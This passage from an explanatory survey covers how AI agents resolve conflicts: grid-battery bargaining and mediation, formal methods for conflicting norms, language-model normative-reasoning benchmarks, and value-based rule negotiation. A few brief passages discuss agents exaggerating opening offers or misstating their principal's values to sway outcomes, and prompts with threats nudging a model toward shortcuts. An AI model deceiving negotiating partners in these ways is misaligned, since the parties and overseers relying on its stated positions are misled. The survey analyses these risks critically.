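Fairness is harder to judge. The researchers call an outcome fair if the two agents' scores are close. On average, the gap between the scores was as large with the formula as with bargaining, and it was largest with mediation, which favoured the resilience agent.

The paper bases its claim on a chart of the individual trials. This is reasonable, because averages can hide unfair results. If one agent scored 0.9 and the other 0.3 in half the trials, and the scores were reversed in the other half, both would average 0.6 even though every result was lopsided. The bargaining results varied more from trial to trial and were often further from equal.

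Whether that matters depends on how often the agents meet. For a single important decision, a utility might prefer a procedure that rarely produces a lopsided result. Agents that share batteries every hour can make up for a bad result in the next hour, so the average matters more. A mediator that consistently favours resilience would then be less fair than bargaining that sometimes favours one side and sometimes the other.

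Equal scores are also only one standard of fairness. The agent that did worse averaged 0.60 under bargaining, 0.56 with the formula and 0.51 under mediation, so someone who wants to protect the worse-off agent would choose bargaining. Both standards assume that a score of 0.6 on cost is comparable to 0.6 on resilience. In their 2023 report, Reiman and colleagues warn that putting goals on a common scale does not ensure balance. When they gave decarbonization and resilience equal weight in a central calculation, the result was close to what the decarbonization program would have chosen alone.

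### What the mediator knew

The mediator may have done poorly because it had little information. It was not told that the cost agent gave much more weight to the batteries than to diesel, though it could guess this from the agent's concessions. With both agents' formulas, it could have calculated an efficient compromise directly, as the researchers did to judge the results.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares direct negotiation with mediation in the same 30 simulated markets, each with two resources. In direct negotiation, two language-model agents exchange messages for up to eight turns. In mediation, a mediator proposes trades, which each agent privately accepts or rejects.

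Direct negotiation produced more total benefit than mediation when the agents or the mediator had little or only rough information about the resources' value, because the agents could learn from each other. With precise values, the mediator did better. Giving the same precise values to self-interested negotiators could make their final agreement worse. Negotiation and mediation also differed in their prompts and in the decision-maker's goal, so information may not explain the whole difference.

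If the same holds on the power grid, a utility that uses a mediator should let the mediator see the applications' priorities in confidence. This is easier when one company owns the applications than when competing vendors want to keep their methods secret.

### How far the results apply

The 20 trials all repeat the same hour on the same simulated grid, so they measure how much the model's behaviour varies, not how the procedures perform in different situations. The researchers also had to create part of the dispute by setting the batteries to half full so that the agents would disagree about charging them. In the full-day simulation, the resilience agent would have filled the batteries hours earlier and left them idle in the evening.

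The experiment used only two agents, both running the same model. A third agent would change how the formula behaves, because three pulls may not cancel out, even on a single quantity. More agents would also make bargaining in pairs slower. Agents built on different models might be less evenly matched, as in Project Deal, and a mediator or formula could then be more useful.

The agents had little chance to exaggerate either. Their ideal settings were already at the limits of the equipment, and they had instructions to open with those settings. Exaggeration could help an agent in other cases. If one agent wants to discharge the batteries at 0.3375 MW and the other wants to leave them idle, honest opening offers give a midpoint of about 0.169 MW. If the second agent pretends to want full charging, the midpoint becomes 0, which is what it wants. Later concessions on a single quantity cannot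 move the midpoint, so the lie would decide the outcome unless an agent crossed that midpoint.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. In the published instructions, the researchers tell the mediated cost agent that if the agents fail to agree in ten rounds, "you will not be considered in the future." This threat gives an agent a reason to accept a bad compromise. It also differs from the formula's actual rule, under which the last centre takes effect. Under that rule, an agent that likes the current centre can safely wait.

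*Under Pressure* (2026) found that this kind of language can change a model's behaviour. In its experiments, a very small model received the same four tasks with different emotional wording. The model used language suggesting a shortcut in 11 of 20 runs when the prompts put it under pressure, in only 2 when they made explicit threats, and in none when they were calm. A larger model may react differently, so the researchers at PNNL would need to rerun their trials without the threat to find out how much it mattered.

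The experiment also lacks a comparison with the simplest alternative, the fixed priorities that telecom operators use. Reiman and Mukherjee make a similar comparison for three conventional programs, which aimed to reduce costs, keep energy in reserve and lower the voltage. When the designers assigned each device to one program, the programs achieved on average 89.1% of what each could have achieved with sole control. With the single-round game, the average was 95.4%. The voltage and reserve programs improved, while the cost program fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.9%.

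On a single utility's grid, the platform controls the equipment and so enforces the outcome, as in a telecom network. It can also check the final settings against safety limits before they take effect, and Reiman and Mukherjee describe how it could detect a malicious program and cut off its influence. But if a customer or another company owns the battery, Reiman and Mukherjee say the owner can decide whether to follow the proposed setting, depending on payment, regulation or how the utility could respond. They leave open how the parties should reach or enforce an agreement.

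## Reasoning about conflicting norms: a contract for shared computing

The power-grid agents disagreed because they had different goals. A single agent can also face a conflict when its principal has accepted rules that the agent cannot follow all at once. For example, *Norm Refinement* (Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, 2006) describes a research facility with a contract to analyse a company's data. The contract requires the facility to deliver the results, forbids it to disclose the data, and leaves no money for outside computing.

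The facility needs an analysis service on the Grid, a network of computers that institutions share, and its agent finds two. A non-profit organisation offers the analysis for free but requires users to make their data public. A commercial provider keeps the data private but charges more than the facility's budget allows.

### How a program finds the conflict

Kollingbaum and colleagues write each norm as a short formula that gives its type, the party it applies to, and the action or result it covers. Their examples use toy blocks, but the notation also suits the facility's norms. X and Y stand for any recipient.

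| Norm | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The facility must deliver the results. | obligation(facility, achieve delivered(results)) |
| Confidentiality | It must not disclose the data to anyone. | prohibition(facility, perform disclose(data, X)) |
| Budget | It must not pay anyone for computing. | prohibition(facility, perform pay(Y)) |
| Deposit | It must put the data in a public repository. | obligation(facility, perform disclose(data, repository)) |
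| Fee | It must pay the commercial provider. | obligation(facility, perform pay(provider)) |

The first three norms come from the contract with the company. The deposit norm applies only if the facility signs up with the free service, and the fee norm only if it signs up with the commercial one.

A program compares the confidentiality and deposit norms by looking for a value of X that makes their actions identical. If X is "repository", the facility would be both forbidden and obliged to do the same thing. This kind of matching is called unification, and Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) list it among the main techniques for detecting conflicts in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*.

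The prohibition covers every recipient, so the facility cannot make the deposit without breaking it. If the free service accepted a deposit in any public repository and the company objected only to foreign ones, the two norms would overlap only partly, and the agent could comply with both by choosing a domestic repository.

The program needs a list of what each action causes if the free service's terms require only that users run their jobs on its standard system, and that system publishes the data. Matching formulas alone would miss the conflict. Kollingbaum and colleagues therefore give their agents a list of each plan's effects. A plan is consistent with the norms if it is not itself forbidden, has no forbidden effects, and undoes nothing the agent is obliged to achieve.

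Both of the facility's plans fail this test. Both deliver the results, but the free service publishes the data and the commercial service requires spending money. Kollingbaum and colleagues call an obligation inconsistent when every plan for meeting it breaks some norm. It is weakly consistent if at least one plan breaks none, which is enough for the agent to comply, and strongly consistent if no plan breaks any.

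The agent can run this check before it signs up with either service. It keeps the plans that failed and labels each with the norm it would break, so the agent can still choose one of them.

### Six ways out

The table applies the usual remedies to the facility's problem.

| Remedy | Example | What the facility can then do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the norms | Put the budget below delivery and confidentiality | Use the commercial service | Nobody |
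| Drop a norm | Give up on delivery | Keep the data private and spend nothing | Nobody |
| Narrow a prohibition | Confidentiality covers only customers' names | Remove the names and use the free service | The company |
| Widen an obligation | The free service accepts any dataset as a deposit | Deposit an old dataset and use the free service | The free service |
| Add a permission | The facility may spend $3,000 on this analysis | Use the commercial service | The company |
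| Rewrite the clause | The contract includes a computing budget | Use the commercial service | The company |

The agent can rank or drop norms without asking anyone when it decides what to do, but the facility's obligations stay the same. If the agent gives up on delivery, the company can still claim for breach of contract.

The other four remedies need someone else's consent, so the agent has to bargain. It can use the formulas to work out what to ask for, by testing whether a proposed change would leave at least one plan that breaks no norm. The formulas do not show which change is best. If the fee is $3,000 and publication would cost the company $50,000 in lost business, the company should pay the fee, but neither figure appears in the norms.

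### When ranking rules disagree

Most of the methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed rank the norms. Three traditional legal principles are common: prefer the norm from the higher authority, the more specific norm, or the more recent one.

Suppose the facility signs the company's contract in January and joins the free service in March. The deposit norm is more recent than the confidentiality norm. It is also more specific, since it names one recipient. Both principles therefore tell the agent to publish the data. Authority doesn't help, because neither the company nor the service outranks the other. (If the data included medical records, a privacy law could outrank both contracts.)

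Now suppose the facility joined the free service first. The confidentiality norm is then more recent, so the agent should keep the data private under the recency principle but still publish it under the specificity principle. A program that uses both principles needs another rule for which to apply first.

In the original order, both principles give the same bad answer. The facility can't cancel its promise to the company by making the opposite promise to someone else. Recency is a sensible principle when one person issues both norms and may have changed their mind, but here the norms come from different parties.

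### A logic that rejects specificity

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) argues that specificity should not be a separate principle. "Deontic" means concerned with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A defeasible calculus is a set of inference rules whose conclusions can be withdrawn when new information arrives.

The calculus builds on two kinds of inheritance:

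- An obligation extends to more general actions. If the facility must deposit the data in the repository, it must disclose the data to someone.
- A prohibition extends to more specific actions. If the facility must not disclose the data to anyone, it must not deposit the data in the repository.

Either inference fails if the same person later contradicts it. Suppose the company first says "Do not disclose the data" and later "You must deposit the data in the repository". The second statement creates an exception for the repository, and all other disclosures stay forbidden. In the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the earlier obligation. The later statement prevails in both cases, whereas a rule that favoured the more specific statement would require the deposit each time.

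Preferring the more specific norm can seem to resolve a conflict when there is none. Suppose the company says "You must deposit a dataset" and "You must not deposit the sales figures". The more specific statement appears to win, whichever comes first, but the facility can follow both by depositing a different dataset. Olson and colleagues therefore call the preference for specific norms a "red herring".

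As they acknowledge, their argument depends on accepting inheritance, which has some odd consequences. For example, if you must post a letter, it follows that you must post it or burn it, because posting it counts as doing one or the other. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox.

Recency can also give the wrong result when both norms come from the same source. Suppose the company asks the facility in January to send a copy of the data to its auditor. In March it sends all its contractors a standard notice not to disclose its data. The calculus cancels the auditor's copy, although the company probably forgot to exempt the auditor. Lawyers usually presume instead that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in place.

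The same three researchers built a related set of rules into a chat program called SocialBot, described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026). By default, SocialBot is not allowed to share a user's preferences unless the user has permitted it. In one test dialogue, a user called Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should decline to say. The permission doesn't mention Socrates and the prohibition doesn't mention juice, so neither is an exception to the other, and in such cases the prohibition takes precedence.

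SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 dialogues. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the correct answers, so the result shows that the program follows their rules, not that users would agree with them. SocialBot also handled only one kind of action, and because it followed one person's norms at a time, it could not have weighed the company's norms against the free service's.

### Which arguments survive

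A person deciding what the facility should do would probably consider reasons as well as rules. Argumentation, one of the remedies for clashes between network controllers, works with reasons. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced its abstract form in 1995, which leaves out the content of the arguments and represents only which ones attack which.

Take three arguments about the free service:

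- **A:** The facility should publish the data, because that is the only way to deliver the results within the budget.
- **B:** The facility should not publish the data, because the contract forbids disclosure.
- **C:** The contract's ban does not cover these data, because the company published them itself last year.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

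| Set | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | B attacks A, and nothing in the set attacks B |
| B | No | C attacks B, and nothing in the set attacks C |
| C | Yes | Nothing attacks C |
| A and B | No | B attacks A |
| B and C | No | C attacks B |
| A and C | Yes | C attacks B, the only argument that attacks A |
| A, B and C | No | The set contains both attacks |

The empty set is also admissible, since it has no members to defend. A complete extension is an admissible set that includes every argument it defends. C defends A, so C alone is not complete. A and C together are the only complete extension, so those two arguments survive and the facility may publish. If the company turns out to have published a different dataset, C disappears. Nothing then attacks B, so B survives and A does not.

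### Colouring a map of conflicts

Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation that appeared online in 2025, applies argumentation to larger sets of norms. The basic method has four steps:

1. Draw a point for each norm and a line between any two norms that conflict.
2. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
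3. Score each colour with a chosen rule, such as how many norms it contains or how often its norms outrank the ones they conflict with.
4. Keep the norms of the highest-scoring colour and drop the rest.

Suppose the facility has signed up with both services, so all five of its norms apply. One line joins confidentiality and deposit, and another joins budget and fee. Two colours are enough, but they can be assigned in more than one way. The colouring procedure Joyce used in the tests breaks some ties arbitrarily, and the outcome here depends on how it breaks one of them.

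| | First colour | Second colour |
|---|---|---|
| One result | Delivery, confidentiality, budget | Deposit, fee |
| Another result | Delivery, confidentiality, fee | Budget, deposit |

If the agent keeps the colour with more norms, it keeps the first colour either way. With the second result, it pays the commercial provider and delivers the analysis. With the first, it has to deliver the analysis without disclosing the data or spending money, which is impossible. The map doesn't show this problem because its lines join only pairs of norms, and the facility could follow any two of those three norms.

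Joyce proves that the chosen set is always admissible, whatever the colouring procedure or scoring rule. Norms of the same colour have no line between them, so none attacks another. The proof also assumes that every attack goes both ways, so each norm defends itself by attacking anything that attacks it.

Under that assumption, every set without an internal conflict is admissible, and the proof guarantees only that no two of the chosen norms are marked as conflicting on the map. If the attacks in the earlier example went both ways, the set containing only B would be admissible. The agent could then refuse to publish because of the contract's ban, even though C shows that the ban doesn't apply.

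The proof also doesn't show that the surviving norms are morally right, since it would hold even for a scoring rule that preferred the most harmful norms. Suppose a hospital has one norm that protects its patients' records and three agreements to publish them in different databases. Choosing by number of norms would keep the three agreements and drop the patients' protection. The dissertation's formula for preferring recent norms also mistakenly gives points to a norm for being older than the ones it conflicts with, and the proof doesn't reveal this mistake because the chosen set is still admissible.

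A program therefore needs some other way to judge which norms matter most, such as the ethical standards discussed later. Santos and colleagues found that the research they surveyed hardly dealt with the moral side of norm conflicts.

Joyce tested the method on random maps of 16 norms. The method kept more norms than random removal did, but fewer than an existing method that looks for the largest admissible set. A more advanced version narrows the losing norms instead of dropping them completely. If one norm requires work from nine to five and another requires lunch from twelve to one, it keeps lunch and limits work to the remaining hours. For the facility, this could mean keeping the data confidential except for the deposit, but the company would still have to agree.

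### Weighing violations when the outcome is uncertain

So far, the agent has known what each plan would do. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, consider a cleaning robot that knows only the chances. They give each of its norms a weight:

- Keep the rooms clean: 1
- Don't interrupt people who are talking: 5
- Don't get damaged: 200
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured: 40,000

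At every step, the robot can suspend a norm for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step into the future reduces the penalty by 1%. The robot calculates the expected total penalty for each way of acting and chooses the one with the lowest.

In one simulation, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, and cleaning up the water costs 200, so the robot waits.

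In another example, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

In a third simulation, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance they will still be talking, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot can then leave the glass on the floor forever, with a penalty of 1 per step that shrinks by 1% each time and adds up to 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

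That last decision depends on how quickly future costs shrink. If they fell by 0.1% per step instead of 1%, leaving the glass forever would cost 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

The same method could help the facility. Suppose its agent gives confidentiality a weight of 200, delivery 50 and the budget 20, and treats each weight as the penalty for breaking that norm. Paying the fee carries the lowest penalty, so the agent pays it. Now suppose the free service lets users apply for an exemption from publication after the analysis, and grants 95% of requests. The expected penalty for using it is 0.05 × 200 = 10, which is less than the 20 for paying the fee, so the agent uses the free service. An agent that ranked confidentiality strictly above the budget would pay the fee however small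 the risk of publication became.

As with the network controllers' goals, someone has to choose the weights. If the facility does, it decides how much risk to take with the company's secrets. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar method that also counts the value of reaching goals. In its example, an agent advises rescue workers after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and requires a water supply. The workers must stop distributing water for a time if they detect poison in it, and breaking this rule carries a penalty of 10 points. If the agent could find no other way to run the hospital, it would gain a net 15 points by recommending that they keep distributing poisoned water. A penalty above 25 would prevent this, but the designers would have to foresee the problem.

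Kasenberg and Scheutz's method also becomes slow as the number of norms grows. The robot can keep or suspend each norm, so with 10 norms it has 1,024 combinations to consider at every step, and with 20 it has more than a million.

### How well language models handle norms

All these methods need norms in a precise form, but real contracts are written in ordinary language. A language model could translate a contract into that form for a program to reason about, or reason about the contract directly. Either way, it has to identify what the contract requires, forbids and permits.

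*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested the basic logic with 640 short problems, in which the model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise. For example, "It is obligatory to answer" implies "It is permitted to answer", so "It is not permitted to answer" implies "It is not obligatory to answer". Even the best models were often inconsistent on such inferences, and models were more likely to make mistakes when a conclusion contradicted common sense. In a separate set of problems with two premises, negation caused particular difficulty.

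These problems follow standard deontic logic, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so norms cannot conflict. If the facility has signed both contracts, however, it is obliged to deposit the data and not permitted to deposit it. A model that applied the logic perfectly would have to reject one of those facts. The test therefore measures whether a model understands the terms, but not whether it could deal with a conflict.

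A word like "must" can also mislead a model, since it can express a guess rather than a duty, as in "The fee must have gone up." *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines whether such words lead seven models, including GPT-4o, to infer obligations where there are none. It reports that having the models reason through examples helped to correct the bias.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) sets harder and more realistic tasks. Its 6,232 questions cover US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or writes a program to compute the answer in Prolog, a language for logical rules. Some of the programming prompts include worked examples.

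Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on the hardest cases. The table shows the best score any of them achieved with each approach. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others give macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to both possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common.

| Task | Hard cases | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
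|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 35 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| Baggage fee | 80 | 38 | 40 | 91 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 70 | 53 | 49 |
| Immigration appeal | 28 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 32 | 46 | 47 |

No model or approach was best on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86% of the baggage fees right when it wrote a program after seeing examples, but only 6% when it answered directly. On the yes-or-no tax questions, it scored 70 when it answered directly and 29 when it wrote a program after seeing examples. A method chosen because it worked on one kind of rule could therefore do badly on another.

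The scores do not show how often models misread ordinary rules, because Dou and colleagues selected difficult cases. The scores are also imprecise because the samples are small. The 44% score for tax amounts, for instance, has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tasks also mostly test whether a model can apply a set of rules, not whether it can choose between rules that conflict.

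Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran without errors. A translation mistake at the facility could therefore go unnoticed with any of the methods in this section. If a model translated the confidentiality clause as "Do not disclose the data to competitors", the program would find no conflict with a deposit in a public repository. The agent would then publish the data, even though every step of its reasoning after the translation was correct.

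## Negotiating the rules: agents that represent different values

The research facility's agent had to deal with norms already in force. Organisations that set up a shared system can instead have their agents negotiate the norms beforehand. *Nova* (short for Norms and Values; Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for doing this. Each agent represents values such as patient safety, privacy or national security, and the agents look for a rule they will all accept.

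In the main example, a hospital and a government agency disagree about access to patients' records. The hospital puts privacy first, and the agency puts national security first.

### The parts of a rule

Aydoğan and colleagues write a norm as a type followed by four entries:

authorisation(government agency, hospital, national security case, access patient records)

The first entry is the subject, the party the norm applies to. The second is the object, the other party in the relationship. The third is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the fourth is the action or result. This norm means the hospital authorises the agency to access patients' records in a national security case.

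The other types are commitments and prohibitions. A commitment is an obligation to the object, as when physicians commit to the hospital to treat patients. A physician who breaks a commitment or a prohibition is accountable to the hospital. Under an authorisation, the hospital is accountable to the agency, and it breaks the norm if the agency presents a case and cannot get the records. This makes an authorisation stronger than a simple permission.

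### How an agent revises a rule

To see how a rule affects its values, an agent consults an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how terms relate to each other. The agents share a public ontology that provides common names for roles, actions and values, and links general terms to more specific ones. For example, "everyone" includes the government agency, and "government officer" is narrower than the whole agency.

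Each agent also has a private ontology, which records what helps or harms each value. For example, it might list a patient's consent as promoting privacy, and rank written consent, which leaves a record, above verbal consent. For patient safety, verbal consent ranks higher because it is quicker to get in an emergency.

The agent uses these entries to judge whole norms. Roughly, a commitment or authorisation promotes a value if its action does, and a prohibition promotes a value if it forbids something harmful to that value. (The full definition also compares the action with the norm's condition.) The agent can then revise the other side's latest offer in three ways:

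- **Actor revision** changes the subject or object, for example from the whole agency to one officer.
- **Proposition revision** changes the condition or the action, for example from verbal to written consent.
- **Type revision** changes the type, for example from an authorisation to a prohibition.

### Four offers over patients' records

The table follows a short negotiation from the paper. The last two columns compare each offer with the one before it.

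| Offer | Proposed rule | Revision | Privacy | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agency | The agency may access patients' records at any time | None | | |
| 2. Hospital | The agency may not access them | Type | Better | Worse |
| 3. Agency | The agency may access them when there is a national security case | Type and condition | Worse | Better |
| 4. Hospital | A government officer may access them when there is such a case | Subject | Better | Worse |

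The third offer restores the agency's access but concedes more than the first, because the agency now needs a case. The fourth keeps that condition and limits access to an officer. The agreed rule is neither side's first choice, and neither side proposed an officer or a condition at the start.

Nova scores a revision by adding the weights of the values it helps and subtracting the weights of those it harms. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing access from the agency to an officer then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the agency reverses these weights, the same change scores −0.4 for the agency.

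These scores ignore the size of a change. Narrowing access from everyone to the agency also scores 0.4 for the hospital, although it shuts out far more people. The hospital's agent would even give 0.4 to a change that slightly improved privacy and severely damaged national security.

The agent adds up the scores of successive revisions to compare possible offers. It starts with offers that are many improvements away from the other side's opening position, then settles for fewer improvements as the deadline approaches. It accepts any offer that scores at least as high as the one it would make next.

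### A test with 16 students

Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students negotiate for the government agency against a program that represented the hospital. Seven students had a strict target, which was unrestricted access for the agency or one of its officers. The other nine had a flexible target and could settle for access by one officer who presented a national security case.

Each student had five minutes to negotiate with Nova and another five with a simpler baseline program. The baseline also started with its best offer, but it conceded one step at a time regardless of how much time was left. The table shows the averages.

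| Measure | Strict target, Nova | Strict target, baseline | Flexible target, Nova | Flexible target, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both sides' scores (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Opponent was collaborative (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Opponent's approach made sense (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

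Nova's lead in the two sides' scores is large but not statistically significant (p = 0.08 and 0.09). The only significant differences are in the three kinds of rating, and only among students with the flexible target.

Nova probably did better because it reached agreement more often. Six of the 16 students failed to reach a deal with the baseline. If those failures counted as 0, the baseline's completed deals averaged about 0.5 in both groups, the same as Nova's overall average. Warm agents in the MIT competition also did better because they reached agreement more often. The average doesn't show how evenly the two sides gained.

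Another problem is that every student faced Nova first, according to the published instructions. Some may have been tired in the second negotiation, or held out for too much after getting a good deal in the first. Aydoğan and colleagues propose larger studies with people, as well as simulations with many more runs.

### What an outsider can check

The record of offers lets an auditor trace where each part of the rule came from. In the example, the agency introduced the national security condition and the hospital narrowed access to an officer. The auditor can also compare each change with the values an agent claims to represent. If the hospital's agent had widened access from an officer to the whole agency without getting anything in return, the auditor would see that in the record.

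The agreed rule also has a gap. It authorises an officer to access records when there is a case, but it doesn't forbid access when there isn't one. Forbidding it would take a second norm, and the experiment covered only one norm at a time.

The record does not include the agents' weights or private ontologies. If the hospital's agent concedes on privacy, an auditor can't tell whether it did so because the deadline was close or because its designers had given privacy too little weight. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that future agents could disclose which values they prioritise and explain why they reject an offer. The study measured transparency by the students' own view of whether their opponent's approach made sense, and did not test whether outsiders could audit a negotiation.

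### Rules proposed by language models

Language-model agents can propose rules in ordinary language, so nobody has to build an ontology first. In some recent experiments they also vote on the rules. Unlike in Nova, where either side can refuse a rule, a majority can then impose one that the outvoted agents consider worse than having no rule.

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had ten open models respond to legal dilemmas about AI. In each round, every model proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. Over 120 rounds, DeepSeek-R1's proposals won 21 times and Llama 2's won 16 times, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won once each. Another 30 rounds had no clear winner. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance.

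The models in this experiment had no principals and no assigned values, so the winners were the models whose proposals attracted votes. If the models represented real parties, the choice of model could affect whose values the rules reflected. A newer model would not necessarily help, since Llama 2 did far better than its successor. The models might also vote differently if they had principals. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that an earlier comparison of voting methods for language models tested only agents that voted sincerely.

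A popular rule can also work badly. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents wrote with rules that a search program had found in advance by trial and error. Six agents, all running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game like CoopEval's, but over 40 rounds. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and a multiplier set how much the shared pot grew. Agents could also pay to punish each other. When the agents wrote their own rules, each could propose up to two amendments every ten rounds, and the majority decided whether to adopt them.

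The table shows the results for three multiplier sizes. The score combines productivity, survival and avoidance of harm, and its maximum is about 0.6.

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had developed its rules for a multiplier of 1.5. They required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution reduces the group's total payoff, but the rules still required agents to contribute. The agents that wrote their own rules knew the multiplier and could adapt. In a separate trading game, neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

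In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. A simpler possible explanation is that the search could test many sets of rules and keep the best, whereas the agents had only a few votes per game. The agents sometimes proposed penalties, such as 5% for contributing too little, but their rules relied on voluntary compliance. The hospital and the agency would face the same problem, since Nova has no sanctions either. Aydoğan and colleagues describe sanctions as an interesting addition.

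### People without an agent

By agreeing to the rule, the hospital and the agency show that each prefers it to no deal. The patients, whose records are at stake, have no agent in the experiment. The students were given six possible conditions for access and told to like the patient's consent least. The rule agreed in the example doesn't require consent. It makes the hospital accountable to the officer for providing access, but nobody is accountable to the patient.

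Suppose the two sides are choosing between two versions of that rule. In the first, patients never learn that an officer has read their records. In the second, the hospital tells them within a month. Telling them takes some work and may complicate an investigation, so the first version is worth 6 points to the hospital and 7 to the agency, and the second is worth one point less to each. The patients lose 5 points under the first version and only 1 under the second. Both negotiators prefer the first version, although the second has a total 2 points higher when the patients' losses are included.

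The students in the experiment could not have proposed the second version, because they built their offers from fixed menus and telling the patient was not one of the six conditions. Whoever writes the shared vocabulary therefore limits which rules the parties can agree on.

Aydoğan and colleagues argue that Nova leads to mutually acceptable outcomes because all the agents participate equally. They also propose experiments with more than two agents, so the patients could have their own agent. That agent could refuse a rule, but this might not give it much bargaining power. If the agency could get all the records through the courts when talks failed, the patients' agent would have to accept almost any rule that was slightly better for the patients than full disclosure.

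The patients' agent could also misunderstand what patients want. Some may care most about secrecy, while patients with a rare disease may want researchers to see their records. *Fair Agents* (2026) observes that many systems assume people's values can be written down as fixed policies, and that researchers have paid little attention to identifying and checking those values. It adds that developers, who control a system's design, may have different values from the people it affects. If the designers of the hospital's agent left out the entry that favours verbal consent in emergencies, the agent could agree to a rule that delays treatment, and nothing in the negotiation would reveal the mistake.

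An agent may also misstate its principal's values on purpose. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that language-model agents tell each other which values they are committed to, so that they can search more widely for solutions that suit both. It leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming such commitments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) defines a measure of how often an agent changes the outcome in its favour by misstating its valuation. Researchers can calculate this in an experiment because they wrote the true valuation into the agent's instructions. The hospital could not calculate it for the agency's agent, whose true valuation it would not know. The measure also leaves out honest mistakes that hurt the agent's own principal, such as the missing entry on verbal consent.

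Some newer work still treats consent as the test of success. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models on negotiations between pairs of agents with opposed values, such as one that pursues only personal gain. Another model checks whether both agents have explicitly accepted the same plan. A plan could pass this test even if it put all the burdens on a third person.

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, instead use agents to play people with a stake in a public policy. The system reports who would be affected and the reasons behind each position, as well as which policy they prefer. A human decision-maker can then see objections that a consensus would have hidden. In the hospital example, a simulated patient might point out that nobody had planned to tell patients about the searches. The hospital would still have to ask real patients whether they accept the rule.

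## Applying an ethical standard: agents that protect the worst-off

The hospital and the government agency could agree on a rule that was bad for patients because neither had to consider the patients' losses in their negotiation. An agent that applies an ethical standard judges an outcome by its effects on everyone, including people who have no agent to represent them. Its designers have to choose that standard, and reasonable standards can rank the same outcomes differently.

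Suppose a bakery, a café and a school share a delivery van, and their agents are choosing between three timetables. If they can't agree, the van stays parked and each gets 0 points.

| Timetable | Bakery | Café | School | Total | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 216 |

Timetable A has the greatest total, but the school gets almost nothing. The maximin principle, which the philosopher John Rawls advanced, selects B because it makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. The Nash bargaining solution selects C, which has the largest product. All three timetables are Pareto efficient and all three agents prefer any of them to a parked van, so neither efficiency nor the agents' self-interest settles the choice.

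### How an agent learns to help

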